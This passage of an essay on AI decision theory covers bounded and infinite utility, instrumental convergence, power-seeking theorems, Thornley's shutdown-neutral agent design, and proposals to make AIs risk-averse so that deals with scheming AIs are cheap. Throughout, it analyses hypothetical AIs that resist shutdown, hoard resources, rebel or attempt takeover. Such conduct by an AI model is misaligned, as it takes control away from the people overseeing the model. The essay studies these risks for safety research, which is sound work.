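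Gambles with smaller and smaller probabilities would be more informative. Suppose a model that maximizes expected utility can choose either a cup of coffee for certain or a gamble that gives it some chance of endless happiness and otherwise nothing. If it refuses a one-in-a-thousand chance, it values endless happiness at no more than 1,000 times the value of the coffee. If it accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance, it values endless happiness at a trillion times the coffee or more. A single refusal at any positive probability would therefore rule out infinite utility, but no number of acceptances could prove it.

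This assumes that the model's answers reflect stable preferences. The models that bid more for the capped St Petersburg game than for the original didn't seem to have stable preferences between them. A model might also refuse the gamble in a questionnaire but behave differently when it can act, or refuse it because it treats the question as a trick.

### What finite training leaves open

Finite training signals have been enough to produce models that can calculate the St Petersburg game's expected value and complete long programming tasks, but these systems don't necessarily have finite goals. A reward changes how a system behaves during training, and the system may end up pursuing something other than the reward. Even a system that learned exactly what its developers rewarded could extend it in different ways. Suppose developers train an agent to make paperclips in episodes where it can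 never make more than 1,000. The agent might value every clip equally without limit, or it might value the first million equally and give no value to any beyond that. These two agents would make the same choices in every training episode, so the developers couldn't tell from rewards or behavior which one they had built. The agents' choices would differ only when they had a chance of making more than a million clips.

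Human evolution suggests that finite training doesn't always produce finite goals. None of our ancestors had infinitely many descendants, but some people still came to value endless life above everything finite. Language models learn from what those people wrote, including Pascal's argument, so they could acquire the same concern without ever receiving an infinite reward. However, the low bids in Hayden and Platt's experiments suggest that most of the human behavior they could learn from doesn't show this concern.

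## Does an agent with limited goals still want unlimited resources?

The bridge agent gives infinite outcomes no weight, but it might still want a great deal of money, steel and influence. Money would pay for more inspectors, and influence could stop the town council from demolishing the bridge. An agent can have a reason to gather as many useful resources as it can, even if it places no final value on anything infinite.

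Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he claims that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are survival, resources, information and keeping one's final goal unchanged. Even the coffee agent has a reason to stay switched on until noon.

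### Exactly a million paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Even after making them, the AI can never be completely sure of the count, because its sensors or memory might be faulty. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, reducing this doubt still raises the AI's expected utility, so it keeps gathering resources to check its work.

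Suppose the AI has a 1% doubt left, and each doubling of its resources halves the doubt. The last column shows its expected utility if each doubling also lowers that utility by 0.001, perhaps because an accident during the expansion could destroy some clips.

| Doublings | Doubt left | Gain from the last doubling | Expected utility if doubling is free | Expected utility if each doubling costs 0.001 |
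|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.9975 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0.99875 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.0625% | 0.999375 | 0.995375 |

If doubling its resources has no downside, the AI never has a reason to stop. After 20 doublings, it has a million times its original resources and a doubt of less than one in 100 million, and it still prefers to double again. If each doubling has a downside as bad for the AI as 0.1 percentage points of added doubt, it stops after the third, because the fourth would reduce its doubt by only 0.0625 points.

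A bounded goal alone doesn't stop an AI from acquiring more resources, but even a small cost can if it stays constant. If the cost halved with each doubling of resources, as the gain does, every gain would be five times its cost and the AI would never stop. This could happen with an agent that gets better at acquiring resources as it grows.

A deadline also limits the bridge agent's demand for resources, since it has no use for them after January 1, 2040. Until then, it has the same reason as the paperclip AI to remove its remaining doubts.

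### An agent with a random goal

Bostrom's claim is about what most goals have in common. Tarsney (2025) makes it precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by considering an agent with a randomly chosen utility function. The choice favors no outcome in advance and rules out only utility functions that would make the agent indifferent to everything. The agent maximizes expected utility over finitely many possible outcomes, so its utility is bounded and the model involves no infinities.

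Tarsney treats power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position allows every gamble that another allows, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, but it may have no use for the extra gambles. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might roughly do, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

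Real choices are rarely so clear, because most options make some things possible and rule out others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. One of his examples has ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

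| Agent | Expected utility of option A | Expected utility of option B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Predicting which option most agents would choose requires knowing which kind is more common. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may not help much in predicting what agents will do.

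He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. If friends are ordering pizza and each would happily accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Agents have to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### From useful to likely

Bostrom argues that because power would help agents achieve their goals, many agents will probably pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this step needs more support. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, someone would have to show that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity.

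This is a good reply for agents that care about many things. But the bridge agent cares only about its bridge, so it would have no scruples about robbing a bank, although it might worry about losing its maintenance job.

Thorstad also criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and discounts later rewards. The theorem compares goals by swapping the rewards of different states. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with three states, where it can move freely or stay put. If the four states have different rewards and the agent is patient, it goes wherever the highest reward is. The highest reward is in the room in three-quarters of the possible arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown under most of the rearranged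 goals.

Thorstad replies by imagining that engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, 97% of the arrangements favor Dreamland. If this kind of counting predicts behavior, engineers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Someone could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between the 97 states, so their number shouldn't matter. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection but notes that it also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

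He adds that we learn little about how likely an agent is to have a bad goal by counting the possible bad goals. A man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her doesn't become more dangerous when someone lists further crimes he could commit against her. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training might do the same for an AI.

But training could also make a desire for power more likely. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, notes that many training tasks will require AIs to acquire resources, which may reinforce a drive to acquire them. Thorstad's criticism shows that the theorem can't establish what trained agents will do, which leaves open whether they will seek power.

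Lučiūnas argued that infinite utility would make every capable agent seek power. In Turner's and Tarsney's models, which don't use infinite utility, agents still have reasons to seek power.

### An agent that doesn't care how long it lasts

Survival is useful for almost any goal, so an agent might resist shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence. In 2025, Thornley proposed a design meant to prevent this. Its central condition, as stated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that the agent prefers one possible history to another only if they have the same length. It may prefer a ten-day run with many paperclips to a ten-day run with few, but it has no preference between any ten-day run and any eleven-day run. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so having no preference means choosing at random.

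With some further conditions, he proves that such an agent won't resist shutdown when resisting is costly:

1. The agent has no preference between possible runs of different lengths. Under some extra assumptions, it also has no preference between gambles unless exactly the same lengths are possible in both.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to make one option more likely than another if it has no preference between them. For example, if you like every flavor on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally, you won't bribe the owner to favor mint.
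3. So the agent never pays to make a longer run more likely. Thornley calls this neutrality.
4. Suppose that for every way of resisting shutdown there is a way of allowing it that the agent likes at least as much at every possible length, and prefers at some length. If the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, it won't resist.

Thornley thinks the supposition in step 4 is almost always true, because resisting uses time and energy that the agent could spend on its goal. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can give up one clip to make a longer run more likely:

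| Choice | Clips if shutdown comes after one step | Clips if it comes after two steps | Chance of lasting two steps | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected clips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices at each length separately, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more clip at both lengths.

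This agent understands shutdown but gives no weight to how long it runs. It can correctly estimate that resisting shutdown would give it a 90% chance of lasting longer. Thornley even argues that a competent agent should assign some positive probability to every length of time it might run, whatever action it takes.

Thornley argues that such an agent can still be useful. Under further conditions, it maximizes expected utility as if it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at each moment. If it wants more money in its user's bank account, for example, it can plan and invest, just as a person can save for retirement without trying to live longer.

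One objection is that a trader could exploit the agent's incomplete preferences, as with the jobs in Paris and Rome. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it.

Other objections concern cases the proof doesn't cover. The agent might build a factory on top of its only off switch because that was the most convenient site. It might also build other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf, although exact copies would share its neutrality. Or it might treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power. If it then expected to make 10 clips in the longer run instead of 2, allowing shutdown would no longer be better at every length, and the proof wouldn't apply. Thornley expects it to devote very few resources to resisting in such cases, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

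The experimental evidence comes from very simple agents. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where they could press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose each length with almost equal probability, and to collect nearly as many coins as that length allowed. A grid world is much simpler than an office or a power station, so these results don't show that the method would work on a highly capable AI.

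Even if the design worked, the agent could still want unlimited resources. The design removes survival as an instrumental goal, but not gathering resources. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible in a run of any given length has a reason to gather steel as fast as it can.

### Making extra resources worth less

Forethought proposes limiting how much AIs value resources, in case their goals differ from what their makers intended. It recommends training them to be risk-averse about resources, ideally with a utility of 1 − e^(−aw), where w is the AI's wealth and a sets how cautious it is. This function has the same shape as the satiable agent's, with dollars in place of paperclips. If a is 0.01 per dollar, the first $69 provides about half the maximum utility.

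The aim is to make it cheap to pay an AI not to rebel. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it valued all resources equally, even a completely trustworthy employer would have to offer it more than half the universe. The risk-averse AI values winning at almost exactly 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is worth:

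0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001

The AI slightly prefers a 51% chance of $394 to rebelling for a 50% chance of the universe. This makes it extremely timid, but its makers might welcome that. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

Forethought accepts that this AI would still want more resources. It proposes shaping that desire because removing it might be extremely difficult. The method also depends on the AI doubting that a rebellion would succeed. If the AI thought it had a 99% chance of succeeding and only a 98% chance of being paid, no offer would be large enough. Forethought therefore hopes to make deals with less powerful AIs first and have them help with safety research.

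Too much caution would cause a different problem. An AI that was a hundred times as cautious would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of getting $394, because $10 would already give it nearly everything it wanted.

The recommended formula also puts no lower limit on utility. If the AI could fall into debt, owing $10,000 would have a utility of about −2.7 × 10^43. A one-in-10^40 chance of this debt would outweigh anything the AI could gain, so a mugger could control it with threats. Its designers could prevent this by giving every debt a utility of 0. Forethought warns of a related danger, that an AI that cared only about human welfare and was this averse to risk might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. It advises against combining this kind of caution with a goal of simply maximizing welfare.

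Some evidence suggests that training can make language models more cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a cautious character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave a description to one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, which didn't see the description, to respond as the first did. They did this with two Gemma and two Qwen models and tested the trained models on choices between gambles.

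In one question, an AI with $70,000 could choose between these gambles:

- An 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000, for an average gain of $14,280.
- A 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000, for an average gain of $678,800.

The first gamble is correct under the recommended formula because it has a smaller chance of losing everything. Dhoot and colleagues found that training made the Gemma models nearly as cautious as copies that could see the description, but had less effect on the Qwen models. When they changed the question format, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. For Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became so cautious that it refused gambles it should have accepted.

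All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, which the researchers hadn't intended. The models' interest in wealth hardly changed. These results come from answers to hypothetical questions, and no experiment can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Risk-Averse AIs* doubts that trained caution would carry over to badly misaligned AIs, and suggests that cautious AIs might accept deals until other AIs took over.

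Another objection is that deals may provide less useful warnings. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Risk-Averse AIs* thinks people would take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than an admission an AI was paid to make. *Making deals with early schemers* argues that deals don't necessarily require an AI to value extra resources less as it gets more of them, as long as people can satisfy its goals with fairly few resources. The bridge agent would meet this condition if its makers were willing to maintain the bridge.

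### What would an agent risk for absolute power?

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can be in no better position, whether or not it values anything infinite. If gaining absolute power required no sacrifice, the bridge agent would have as much reason to accept it as the paperclip counter would.

The agents differ in what they would risk for it. Suppose an agent can try to seize absolute power, but failure would leave it with a utility of 0. The table shows how likely success would have to be before it preferred to try:

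| Agent | What it can expect if it doesn't try | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge agent with a sound bridge | A 97% chance that the bridge stands | Above 97% |
| Bridge agent with a failing bridge | A 10% chance that the bridge stands | Above 10% |
| Satiable agent | 10 million clips | Above about 99.9% |
| Counter, if success would bring 10^20 clips | 10 million clips | Above 1 in 10 trillion |
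| Counter, if success would bring infinitely many clips | 10 million clips | Any chance above zero |

A limited goal doesn't guarantee restraint. If its bridge were failing, the bridge agent would accept almost a 90% chance of losing everything, and to anyone in its way it might look just like an agent with unlimited ambitions. But people could change its mind by repairing the bridge, whereas no finite offer would make the counter give up a chance of infinitely many clips.
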